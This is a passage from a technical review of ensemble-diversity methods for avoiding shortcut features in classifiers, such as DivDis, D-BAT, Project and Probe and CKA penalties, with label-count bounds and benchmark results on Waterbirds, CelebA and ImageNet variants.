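If every score is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the head with the highest score is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. Picking the best head itself, when it leads the runner-up by $\Delta$, therefore requires $\varepsilon=\Delta/2$. The formula becomes $2\ln(2K/\delta)/\Delta^2$, which is the bound that Lee and colleagues derive. With $\delta=0.05$ it gives these numbers of labels:

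| Lead of the best head | 2 heads | 64 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 36 | 63 |
| 10 points | 877 | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 21,911 | 39,239 |

The top row is close to the classic shortcut problem, where a background head scores about 50% on balanced images and a good bird head scores over 90%. The bottom row is closer to Teney and colleagues' results on activity photographs, where the best of 64 penalised heads beat the average one by 2.7 points. They used the test labels to pick that head (oracle selection). By this bound, someone without those labels would need about 39,000 labels to be sure of choosing a head within two points of the best.

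The bound assumes that the labelled images are independent random draws from the new setting, and that the heads were fixed before the labels were seen. Using the same labels to set the penalty's strength or to decide when to stop training breaks the second assumption. The bound applies to average accuracy. Comparing two heads by worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds requires estimating eight accuracies, one for each head on each of the four groups. This takes $\ln(320)/0.005$, or 1,154, labels per group, for a total of 4,616.

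The figure of 877 is guaranteed to suffice for any two heads. Deep feature reweighting fits each of its Waterbirds heads to only 532 balanced images (though it draws ten such subsets from a larger labelled set), but that number worked on one benchmark and carries no such guarantee. The number of labels needed for a similar guarantee on a refitted head grows roughly with the number of weights, and a ResNet-50 head has 2,048 weights.

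In practice, choosing between two heads can take far fewer labels than the bound suggests. Only images on which the heads disagree help show which is better, and with two classes, exactly one head is right on each of these. If the bird head is right on 90% of them, a majority vote over five such images picks the wrong head less than 1% of the time. If the heads disagree on half of all images, labeling ten at random yields about five useful labels.

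### Training heads to disagree on unlabelled images

Lee and colleagues build a method on this observation, which they call DivDis, for "diversify and disambiguate". Several heads share a backbone and learn the labels of the training images. They also receive unlabelled images from the new setting, and a penalty compares their predictions there. The full loss is

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\Vert\,p(y)\big).$$

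The first term is the ordinary classification loss. In the second, $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled images, which is zero when one head's prediction doesn't help to guess the other's. The third term keeps each head's mix of predicted classes close to an expected mix $p(y)$. Without it, a head could make the mutual information zero by predicting "landbird" for every unlabelled image.

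A head and its exact opposite disagree on every input but use the same feature, so rewarding disagreement directly, though simpler, doesn't ensure that heads use different features. Mutual information is the same for opposite heads as for identical ones, much as the squared cosine is the same for opposite gradients as for identical ones. If the unlabelled set contains each bird on each background equally often, a shape head and a background head have mutual information 0, while a background head has mutual information $\ln 2$, or 0.69, with either its opposite or an identical head.

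DivDis trains the backbone along with the heads. A trained backbone could defeat the input-gradient penalty by duplicating features, but duplicates don't lower the DivDis penalty, because heads that read copies of the same feature make the same predictions. Lee and colleagues observed this difference on the four-part collages of Teney and colleagues. With shared weights, 16 models trained with the gradient penalty learned the handwritten digit and scored between 50% and 51% on each of the other parts. Taking the best of four DivDis heads for each part gave an average accuracy of 73.5%, about what eight separate networks had reached with the gradient penalty. But DivDis also used unlabelled collages in which the four parts varied independently, and the gradient penalty doesn't need such data.

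After training, someone has to choose a head. By default, DivDis ranks the unlabelled images by how strongly the heads disagree, a person labels the top 16, and DivDis keeps the head with the highest accuracy on them. Labelling random images also works but takes more labels. On composites of a digit and a photograph, one label was enough when the image was chosen by disagreement, while random labelling needed up to 32. A person can also choose a head without labels by looking at heat maps of the image regions each head uses. On the composites, one head's map covered the digit and the other's covered the photograph.

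The following table gives worst-group accuracy, in per cent, after the researchers removed every exception to the shortcut from the training sets. DivDis used two heads and 16 labels.

| Task and shortcut | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| CelebA, open mouth predicted by lipstick | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| CelebA, "attractive" predicted by smiling | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
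| MultiNLI, negation words | 22.8 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

The comparison somewhat favours DivDis, because the other two methods had neither the unlabelled images nor the 16 labels. The 7.0% is also low. Kirichenko and colleagues got 38.4% from ordinary training on similar data. A fairer comparison gives every method the same labels. On Waterbirds and one CelebA task without exceptions, DivDis with four labels beat both deep feature reweighting and ordinary training with 128.

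Selection can't help much if none of the heads is good. On Waterbirds without exceptions, two networks trained from different seeds had 34.8% worst-group accuracy, and adding the DivDis selection step raised this only to 36.0%. The researchers' own version of the input-gradient penalty, also with two members, reached 33.4%. Teney and colleagues normally train dozens of members, so this result is weak evidence against the penalty itself.

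Two medical datasets contain naturally occurring shortcuts. Some chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show a drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC slightly, from 0.717 to 0.737. On Camelyon17, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy at hospitals outside the training set, while the best comparison method with access to the same kind of unlabelled images reached 86.7%. The linear heads that Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad fitted to a frozen backbone reached 82.5% with oracle selection.

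Tuning also requires labels, which papers often don't count. On standard Waterbirds, the rival method Just Train Twice reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy when its settings were chosen with group labels, but 62.5% when they were chosen by average accuracy. DivDis dropped less, from 85.6% to 81.0%. On CelebA, DivDis scored 55.0% either way, while Just Train Twice scored 81.1% with group labels and 40.6% with average accuracy. So DivDis depends less on group labels for tuning, but it isn't always the better method when they are available.

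### Which unlabelled images work

The result on Waterbirds used unlabelled images in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and on water. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, show how much this balance matters. They define the spurious ratio of a dataset as the share of images on which the shortcut gives the correct answer. It is 1 when every background matches its bird, 0.5 when the backgrounds are balanced and 0 when none match.

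D-BAT trains separate models one after another and rewards each new one for disagreeing with the earlier ones on unlabelled images. A calculation for one shape head and one background head, assuming equal numbers of the two kinds of bird, shows why D-BAT and DivDis need different data.

| Spurious ratio | Images on which the heads disagree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.13 |
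| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.69 |

D-BAT trains its second model to disagree with the first on every image. If the first model uses the background, the shape head is therefore the ideal second model at a ratio of 0, where the two disagree on every image. DivDis trains its heads to be independent, so the shape head is ideal at 0.5. At a ratio of 0, DivDis penalises the pair as heavily as two identical heads, because each head's answer can be predicted from the other's. At a ratio of 1, the two heads give the same answer on every image, so neither method can distinguish them.

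Benoit and colleagues prove this pattern for a simple two-dimensional problem. When the ratio is 0, D-BAT's second classifier is the correct one, while DivDis learns a diagonal line between the shortcut and the correct classifier. When the ratio is 0.5, DivDis learns the correct classifier and D-BAT learns the reverse of the shortcut.

In experiments on digit-and-photograph composites, each method also had its own best spurious ratio, and accuracy dropped by up to 30 points at other ratios. Changing the strength of the penalty or the number of models didn't make up the loss. This is a practical difficulty because measuring the spurious ratio requires knowing the shortcut, and diversity training is meant for cases where the shortcut is unknown.

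### The model matters more than the number of heads

A larger set of heads is more likely to include the right one, but Benoit and colleagues prove that diversity alone doesn't guarantee that it will. For a new dataset of $n$ images with two classes, there can be $2n-1$ classifiers such that any two agree on at most half the images and none classifies more than half correctly.

The case of four images is small enough to write out. Suppose the correct labels are $(+,+,+,+)$, and take these seven classifiers:

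$$(-,-,-,-),\quad \pm(+,-,+,-),\quad \pm(+,+,-,-),\quad \pm(+,-,-,+).$$

Any two of the seven heads agree on either two images or none. Six of the heads get two images right, and the seventh gets none right. All seven could fit the training data perfectly, because a flexible enough network can give any answers on images outside that data.

A real network's architecture and pretraining make it more likely to learn some of these patterns than others, and diversity training succeeds when the right pattern is among the likelier ones. Benoit and colleagues tested this with a range of architectures and pretraining methods on two datasets, Waterbirds without exceptions and Office-Home. Office-Home has 65 kinds of everyday object, with product photographs and clip art for training and ordinary photographs for testing. They trained separate models for D-BAT and a shared feature extractor with several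 heads for DivDis. They used an oracle to pick the best member, so the results measure whether the set contained a good classifier.

Replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered performance by 10 to 20 points. No single model was best on both datasets, and ImageNet accuracy poorly predicted which models would do well. The transformer with the highest ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning did significantly worse than the best model in every case, and the one with the third-highest accuracy failed completely with DivDis on both datasets.

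They then tried to close the gap by training more members with the second-best models. The Waterbirds figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| Method and backbone | 2 members | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT, vision transformer | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| DivDis, ResNet-50 pretrained without labels | 49.4 | 51.7 | 49.6 | 48.4 |

Adding members didn't help on Office-Home either, and the accuracy of DivDis declined with 64 heads. D-BAT required too much compute to test at that size. On the collages, by contrast, results with the input-gradient penalty kept improving up to 96 models. That penalty compares gradients and doesn't use unlabelled images, so its members can differ in many ways even when the unlabelled data would allow only one useful disagreement. Results for one kind of penalty therefore may not carry over to the other.

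The best model also depends on the unlabelled data. In a two-class task built from CIFAR-10, Benoit and colleagues found that a simple fully connected network tended to learn one shortcut and a ResNet-18 another. They then changed only the unlabelled images, keeping the training set fixed. When these images always contradicted the first shortcut, D-BAT reached 89.2% with the simple network and 56.7% with the ResNet. When they always contradicted the second, it reached 55.4% with the simple network and 77.0% with the ResNet. D-BAT's first model learns the shortcut its architecture favours, and the second model can avoid that shortcut only if the unlabelled images contradict it.

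### Combining directions instead of choosing one

Choosing a single head wastes information if the right classifier is a mixture of several. Let the frozen features be $(s,b)$, shape and background, and suppose they agree on every training image. Ordinary training finds the direction $(1,1)$, which computes $s+b$. The only perpendicular direction, $(1,-1)$, computes $s-b$, which is zero on every training image. Neither is a good head, because $s+b$ can't classify a gull in a forest and $s-b$ can't classify a gull on a lake. Their average is $s$, which classifies both correctly.

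In *Project and Probe*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to frozen CLIP features. They first train $d$ linear heads on the original training data, each constrained to be exactly perpendicular to those before it. Training cannot trade this constraint against accuracy, as it could a penalty. They then reduce each image to its scores on these $d$ directions and fit a small linear classifier to the scores, using a few labelled images from the new setting.

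Their analysis explains why fewer directions need fewer labels. Let $w^*$ be the best linear head for the new setting, $\Pi_d$ the projection onto the chosen directions and $M$ the number of labels. Leaving out constants and a confidence term, the extra error compared with $w^*$ is at most about

$$\lVert(I-\Pi_d)\,w^*\rVert+\sqrt{\frac{d}{M}}.$$

The first term measures how much of the best head lies outside the chosen directions, and the second measures the error from having few labels. CLIP's features have 1,024 entries. Keeping only 16 directions makes the second term as small as it would be with 64 times as many labels on the full features. This reduction is worthwhile only if those 16 directions contain the core feature. In the experiments, one direction was often enough when the shortcut still worked in the new setting, but images that contradicted the shortcut required more directions.

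The next table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of the method and an ordinary linear probe fitted to the same few labels. Living17 has 17 kinds of animal, with different breeds or species in the test set. FMoW has satellite images of 62 kinds of building or land use, and the test images come from Africa.

| Dataset | Labels in total | Ordinary probe | Project and Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 17 | 87.1 | 91.2 |
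| Living17 | 34 | 95.0 | 95.7 |
| Living17 | 85 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| FMoW | 62 | 17.5 | 20.2 |
| FMoW | 124 | 24.0 | 28.7 |
| FMoW | 310 | 35.1 | 37.2 |

On Living17, the advantage shrinks from four points to less than half a point as labels are added, but the pattern is less regular on FMoW. Chen and colleagues claim larger gains, of 5 to 15 points, across their experiments, which also include Waterbirds, CelebA, Camelyon17 and the collages.

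The label counts in the table exclude the labels used for tuning. The researchers used accuracy on a separate labelled set from the new setting to choose among 54 combinations of three learning rates, three strengths of regularisation and six numbers of directions. Estimating all 54 accuracies to within 5 points takes 1,536 labels by the formula above. The researchers tuned the ordinary probe in the same way, but with only nine combinations. The experiment shows that diverse directions make better use of a few labels, but it doesn't show that 17 labels are enough to run the method.

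### Averaging many diverse heads

*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) averages all the members of an ensemble instead of selecting one. The backbone, a ResNet-50 for images or BERT for text, is trained on the task in the ordinary way and then frozen. Each member has one prototype per class, a point in feature space, and gives a class a higher probability the closer an input's features are to its prototype. The 15 members are trained one after another on different random subsets of the labelled validation data. A penalty on the absolute dot product between prototypes of the same class pushes them towards perpendicular directions.

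The method needs many labels because it uses the whole validation set, but these can be class labels alone, with no record of each image's background. This allows a direct test of whether good labels make diversity unnecessary. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) on the same frozen backbones.

| Dataset | Class labels, refitted linear head | Class labels, prototypes | Group labels, refitted linear head | Group labels, prototypes |
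|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 89.0 | 91.0 | 89.0 | 91.0 |
| CelebA | 73.7 | 81.9 | 86.3 | 87.7 |
| CivilComments | 64.4 | 69.9 | 66.5 | 71.5 |
| MultiNLI | 63.8 | 69.3 | 63.8 | 74.8 |

On CelebA, group labels reduce the diverse ensemble's advantage from 8.2 points to 1.4, as expected. On Waterbirds and CivilComments the advantage hardly changes, and on MultiNLI it doubles to 11 points.

The MultiNLI comparison is doubtful because the refitted head there does worse than the ordinary network it was meant to repair, which scored 66.4%. To and colleagues also list stronger published results for deep feature reweighting with group labels: 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA, 70.1% on CivilComments and 74.7% on MultiNLI. Their own method, on backbones trained for longer, scored 94.1%, 90.3%, 70.8% and 75.3% respectively. The diverse ensemble therefore beats a well-tuned refit by 0.6 to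 2 points.

Only part of that lead can come from diversity. Across four datasets, going from one prototype per class to 15 raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 3.7% in relative terms, or about three points on an accuracy of 85%. More than 15 added nothing. The gain also includes the ordinary benefit of averaging an ensemble. When every member was trained on the same subset, the gains leveled off early. Random subsets helped, and adding the penalty gave the best results. An ensemble of linear heads on random balanced subsets did no better than deep feature reweighting, which fits the earlier finding that linear heads on the same features converge.

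To and colleagues describe choosing the method's settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which ordinarily requires group labels, so the claim that the method can do without them also needs qualifying. But they report that accuracy changes by only 1 to 2 points over a wide range of settings on most datasets, so the method probably doesn't depend heavily on the labels.

### Whether plentiful labels make diversity redundant

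On Waterbirds without exceptions, deep feature reweighting, which refits the head, reached 89.9% worst-group accuracy with hundreds of balanced labels, compared with 82.4% for DivDis with 16 labels. With 128 labels or fewer, refitting did worse than DivDis did with four. The figures come from different laboratories, but they suggest that on this dataset refitting overtakes DivDis somewhere between a hundred and several hundred labels.

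That supports the view that diversity mainly substitutes for labels. It is nearly redundant with enough balanced images to fit a head directly, though an ensemble may still add a point or two. Direct fitting will need more labels to catch up on tasks where the backbone encodes the core feature weakly, because the feature is harder for a refitted head to find and because a method like DivDis, which also trains the backbone, can improve the features themselves.

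The evidence for the input-gradient penalty is weaker, because none of the successes with few labels used it. The closest test is in *Project and Probe*, where Chen and colleagues also fitted small classifiers to features learned with Teney and colleagues' penalty. Those features were good enough when the new images mostly followed the old shortcut. On the Waterbirds and CelebA images that contradicted the shortcut, accuracy stayed low even with 128 labels per class, whereas accuracy with exactly perpendicular directions kept improving as labels were added.

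## Whether a penalty beats different random seeds as models grow

The members of a random ensemble differ only in their random seeds. They can train in parallel, with no extra loss term and no penalty strength to tune. A diversity penalty is therefore worth using only if it beats a random ensemble trained with the same amount of computation. Teney and colleagues showed with their collages that a penalty can do this on very small problems.

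A penalty is harder to justify over different random seeds when networks are larger and data is richer, because the seeds may then produce useful variety on their own, as they did in the ImageNet networks that Zhang and Bottou joined.

### From composite pictures to ImageNet

Yunis tried to carry a diversity method from a toy problem to larger networks. His first method trains networks one after another. After each round it finds the three input directions that matter most in every weight matrix, stores them as the columns of a matrix $V$, and stops later networks from using them by changing each gradient to

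$$\nabla W\,(I-VV^\top).$$

This worked on Shah and colleagues' composites of digits and photographs. The first network used only the digit, so swapping in a digit from the other class made nearly all its answers wrong, while swapping the photograph changed nothing. In late rounds, swapping the photograph caused errors on more than 60% of the composites. Accuracy on ordinary composites fell over the rounds because later networks had to rely on harder features.

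For the larger test, Yunis trained ResNet-18s on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. He then fitted a linear probe to the frozen features to classify CIFAR-100 images.

| Source of the features | CIFAR-100 accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1 |
| Ten networks with different seeds | 29.8 |
| Ten networks with blocked weight directions | 30.4 |
| Ten networks with a penalty on similar representations | 35.7 |

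The wide network came last even though it has 181 million weights, compared with about 110 million for ten small networks combined. Blocking weight directions no longer gave a clear advantage over using different random seeds.

One likely reason is that a large network can easily make its weights perpendicular without learning different features. For example, a vector with a 1 followed by a hundred entries of 0.1 is perpendicular to one with a 1 followed by a hundred entries of −0.1, yet both put by far their largest weight on the first input. A network can also shuffle the order of its units and undo the shuffle in the next layer without changing its output. Yunis found that the networks with blocked directions represented images about as similarly as networks from different seeds did.

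His second method therefore penalises that similarity directly. It uses linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which compares how two networks relate the same images to one another. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' centred features at some layer, with one row per image. Each entry of $XX^\top$ measures how alike two of the images are in the first network, and

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F}$$

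is 1 when the two networks have the same pattern of likenesses, up to scale. The order of the units doesn't affect it. (The thesis prints $XY^\top$ in the numerator, which would depend on that order, but the formula here matches his description.) Each new network pays a penalty for its CKA with one earlier network, drawn at random for every batch.

This penalty beat the random ensemble by six points, with a standard deviation of under half a point on each figure. Every batch needs a forward pass through an earlier network, which adds roughly a third to the computation, so training ten penalised networks takes about as much computation as training 13 ordinary ones. Adding three more seeds to the random ensemble would be unlikely to close the six-point gap. The search for good settings takes more extra computation than the forward passes do, and this comparison leaves it out. Yunis tried different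 layers and penalty strengths from 0.1 to 1,000 and reports the best combination, whereas a random ensemble has no such settings to choose.

The networks also learned from only 10 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A network can separate ten classes while ignoring much of what is in a photograph, so this training leaves more features for a penalty to recover than ordinary ImageNet training would.

A network can do better on a CIFAR-100 probe and still rely on a shortcut. Suppose every background matches its bird in training, and one network's only feature is the bird's shape while another's is the background. Both features take the same values on every training image, so their CKA is 1, the score for identical networks. The input-gradient penalty would give this pair a score of 0. Real features carry more than one kind of information, so their CKA would be lower, but a CKA penalty still compares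 what networks compute on the training images rather than how they would respond if those images changed.

### The same penalty on language models

Yunis repeated the experiment with small language models, eight-layer transformers trained from scratch on BabiStories, a collection of simple stories. He averaged the predictions of six models in each ensemble and tested the ensembles on Simple English Wikipedia, which has similar vocabulary but different subjects. The score is cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the ensemble gave to the actual next token, so lower is better.

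| Six language models | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Different seeds | 7.68 |
| Penalty on similar representations, five versions | 7.69 to 7.72 |
| Penalty on similar predictions, three versions | 7.66 to 7.69 |
| More weight on tokens that an earlier model got wrong, two versions | 7.65 and 7.66 |
| More weight on tokens that an earlier model was unsure about, two versions | 7.65 in both |

The random ensemble again did better on the new data than a single model three times as wide, but no penalty or reweighting clearly improved on the random ensemble. The standard deviations range from 0.01 to 0.05. One of the variants listed at 7.65 is listed at 7.68 in a later comparison, with its members averaged in the same way. So the largest apparent gain is no bigger than the difference between two reports of what seems to be the same method.

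The test may also be too hard to reveal much. Models trained only on simple stories know little about the subjects of an encyclopedia, however varied the models are. A cross-entropy of 7.68 is equivalent to choosing among about 2,200 equally likely tokens, and 7.65 to choosing among about 2,100.

Yunis's explanation is that the penalty changed the representations without changing how the models used them. As evidence, he used CKA to compare the gradients of the prediction loss at each layer. The penalty made both the representations and the gradients less similar in the image networks, but only the representations in the language models.

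The gradients are informative because they depend on the predictions. At the last layer, the gradient of the loss with respect to the features is $W^\top(p-y)$, where $W$ holds the output weights, $p$ the predicted probabilities, and $y$ has a 1 for the correct token and 0s elsewhere. Two models that make the same predictions have the same $p-y$ for every token, so their gradient patterns are usually similar.

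Two networks can have different representations but make the same predictions. Let $s$, $u$ and $v$ be three unrelated patterns of +1 and −1 over a set of images. One network has the features $(s,3u)$ and another has $(s,3v)$, and both base their output on $s$ alone. Their predictions are identical, but their CKA is $1/82$, or about 0.01. Each network can satisfy the penalty just by storing something that its later layers ignore.

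Yunis suggests that language modelling encourages this trick because it needs most of a model's capacity, whereas ten-class image classification leaves enough capacity for a second real solution. That is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in architecture and in how he measured success. A new probe can use anything in the image features, including a pattern such as $u$ that the original network didn't use. On text, he averaged the existing predictions, so an unused feature couldn't help. The difference between the tests may therefore explain part of the contrast between images and text.

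### Why forced disagreement hurts confident classifiers

Penalising similar predictions seems to avoid this problem, because two models that give different answers can't be the same function. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested this on 574 ensembles of image classifiers in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. They used four measures of disagreement and trained each ensemble's models together, usually four per ensemble.

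Their analysis splits the loss of the averaged prediction into two parts:

$$\text{ensemble loss}=\text{average loss of the members}-\text{diversity}.$$

Diversity here means the benefit from averaging, which Şuteu and Şerban also measured. Raising it helps only if the members' average loss rises by less than diversity does.

Rewarding diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks, such as LeNet and an eight-layer ResNet. For larger networks, such as ResNet-18 and DenseNet, it made 61% of 134 ensembles worse and made no significant difference to another 29%. On the full ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18s reached 71.5% accuracy with ordinary training, 71.4% with a mild penalty on diversity, 71.1% with a moderate reward for diversity and 70.2% with a strong reward.

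Abe and colleagues trace this to predictions that are already confident and correct. Suppose two members each give the right class a probability of 0.99. Neither probability can go above 1, so the two can differ noticeably only if one falls. If one falls to 0.60, diversity rises from 0 to 0.03, but the members' average loss rises from 0.01 to 0.26 and the ensemble's loss from 0.01 to 0.23.

When both ensemble members give the correct class a probability of only 0.4, each probability can rise or fall. If one rises to 0.8 and the other falls to 0.3, the average becomes 0.55, which corrects the prediction if there are two classes. Small networks make more of these uncertain predictions, so they have more to gain from differences between members.

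A reward for diversity can't distinguish the two cases in new images. Abe and colleagues examined the test images where the reward had increased disagreement most and found that an ordinary ensemble would have classified most of them correctly.

They also found that ensembles of ResNets kept improving as the networks got wider and deeper. Among small networks, diversity increased with size. Beyond a certain size, diversity fell, and the ensembles improved only because their members did. When they drew ensembles from a large pool of existing networks, the most accurate networks usually made the best ensembles, even though they agreed on nearly everything. The same was true on corrupted ImageNet images. These results suggest that someone who wants accurate averaged predictions should use spare computation for better networks rather than more varied ones.

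The result is less direct evidence about shortcuts. Abe and colleagues evaluated the ensemble's average prediction, which can follow the background even if one member recognises the bird. Their shifted datasets also have no shortcut whose correlation with the label reverses between training and testing.

### Errors that cancel in joint training

*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares et al., 2023) describes learner collusion, another problem with training the members together. If the loss depends on the ensemble's average prediction, members can look diverse by making errors that cancel out.

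Suppose the correct value for a training example is 3, and two models predict $3+c$ and $3-c$. Their average is correct for any $c$. With squared error, each model's loss and the diversity are both $c^2$, so the ensemble's loss is $c^2-c^2=0$. A training objective that depends only on the average therefore does not penalize a large $c$.

The offsets can vary between examples and may not cancel on new data. If the models are off by +2.0 and −1.4 there, their average is off by 0.3. Jeffares and colleagues found that this kind of diversity doesn't carry over beyond the training data and widens the gap between training and test performance. This problem can also arise in regression and in small models, so it is separate from the one with confident classifiers.

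Teney and colleagues give every member its own prediction loss, so such offsets raise that loss when they occur on the training examples. They can still appear on other inputs, as they did when the heads $2s-b$ and $2b-s$ scored a waterbird on land.

Yunis avoided joint training for this reason. But training the networks one at a time had failed on the collages of Teney and colleagues. Neither approach is reliable in general, and switching between them can change a penalty's result as much as changing the model size.

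### Disagreeing on hard ImageNet pictures

The main evidence in favour of a penalty at larger scale comes from *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca, Teney et al., 2024). Its method trains ensemble members to disagree mostly on difficult training images, which avoids some of the harm that Abe and colleagues describe.

It weights each image $n$ by

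$$\alpha_n=\frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell^{\,2}},$$

where $\ell_n$ is the ensemble's loss on that image and $\bar\ell$ is the average loss over the batch. If four images have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6, the average is 0.5 and the weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 6.4. The hard image dominates. Early in training, when all four losses might be four times as large, the weights are only a quarter as large. The members therefore learn the task before the pressure to disagree becomes strong.

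The weight multiplies D-BAT's disagreement loss, which is low when one member assigns a high probability to a class and the other assigns it a low one. The loss is 1.71 if both members give the predicted class a probability of 0.9, and 0.20 if one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1.

Rubinstein and colleagues compare one random pair of members per batch, because comparing all 1,225 pairs in a 50-member ensemble would be slow. The members share an existing DeiT III vision transformer, pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, with all but the last two layers frozen. The random ensemble also trains only those two layers, from different seeds, so both ensembles have the same number of trainable weights.

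With 50 members, averaging the outputs gave 50.6% accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because ResNets misclassify them. The random ensemble reached 38.8%, and an ensemble with varied training settings reached 42.5%. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renderings, the method reached 53.8% and the ensemble with varied settings reached 48.5%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images dropped from 85.4% for a single model to about 84%.

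A twelve-point gain over different random seeds is large, but the penalty may not be its main cause. The next table shows percent accuracy for five members as more of them are compared in each batch.

| Members compared per batch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.4 | 48.1 | 53 |
| 3 | 41.4 | 47.4 | 388 |
| 4 | 40.3 | 46.8 | 423 |
| 5 (all pairs) | 37.6 | 44.9 | 585 |
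| Single model, for comparison | 37.9 | 44.7 | |

The gain disappears when every pair of members is compared, though it should remain if disagreement produced it. Rubinstein and colleagues note that random pairing sometimes makes the members diverse even without the disagreement loss. This could happen if only the chosen pair learns from each batch, since every member would then see a different and much smaller sample of the data. The main comparison has no ensemble that uses random pairing alone, so it can't separate the effect of random pairing from that of the disagreement loss.

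Waterbirds provides better evidence for the penalty because Rubinstein and colleagues turned off random pairing there. Four ordinary networks had 72.0% worst-group accuracy when averaged, compared with 80.6% for four networks trained with the weighted disagreement loss. The best single member improved from 76.5% to 83.5%. DivDis produced a better single member (87.2%) but a worse average (78.3%), and it needed extra images for its members to disagree on.

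The hard images in Waterbirds are presumably the 240 where the bird and background don't match, and the method finds them without background labels. There would be no such images if the shortcut held throughout the training set.

On ImageNet, Rubinstein and colleagues' method improved the average but not the best member. Under oracle selection, it only matched the best of the other methods, and with five members, varying the training settings did slightly better than the dedicated diversity methods. This matters for anyone who wants to find a single model free of a shortcut.

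Model size doesn't have a consistent effect across these studies. With a frozen ResNet-18, a much weaker backbone than the transformer, the method was no more accurate than different random seeds on any of the five test sets. Abe and colleagues found the reverse, with larger networks benefiting less. The number of trainable layers probably doesn't explain the ResNet-18 result, because training one layer on the transformer worked as well as training two.

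The random ensembles may explain the difference. Abe and colleagues trained whole networks, which reach different solutions when their seeds differ. Members that share a frozen backbone have little room to differ. The five models that Rubinstein and colleagues trained from different seeds gave an average of only 1.09 different answers per image on mildly corrupted images. Random seeds are a weaker baseline in this setting, so a penalty, or even random pairing, has more room to improve on them.

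Too much disagreement among members is still harmful. In the version of the method that best detected corrupted images, the five members gave five different answers to almost every image, including ordinary ones. This version's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was 1.0%.

### What carries over to input gradients

None of these experiments used the input-gradient penalty. Yunis compared weights, representations and predictions, and Rubinstein and colleagues compared predictions. Abe and colleagues explicitly excluded penalties on weights, features and gradients. The three studies' findings apply to the input-gradient penalty only where the same mechanism would operate.

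The harm to confident predictions shouldn't carry over directly. Two networks can both give the right class a probability of 0.99 and still have perpendicular gradients, so the penalty doesn't require either to be less confident. It can still reduce accuracy if the data contain only one good feature, because one network then has to use a worse one.

The trick that Yunis suspects in his language models, storing a pattern that the output ignores, wouldn't work against a penalty on gradients either. The networks with features $(s,3u)$ and $(s,3v)$ both base their output on $s$. If they compute $s$ in the same way, their input gradients are identical, whatever ignored pattern each one stores. Yunis's finding that task gradients stayed alike is, if anything, a reason to try such a penalty.

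Noise in image gradients is the more serious concern. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.003, so noisy gradients from networks with different seeds may already give a penalty close to zero, leaving little for training to reduce. Ross and colleagues found closely aligned gradients between seeds, but they used tabular data with far fewer inputs.

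Model size also limits the evidence. Yunis trained all his models from scratch, and his language models are tiny by current standards. A model trained on much of the internet may have more features for a penalty to divide among ensemble members, or so many that different seeds already cover them. Şuteu and Şerban fine-tuned vision transformers, which is closer to current practice, but the diversity term only matched the CIFAR-100 accuracy of separate copies.
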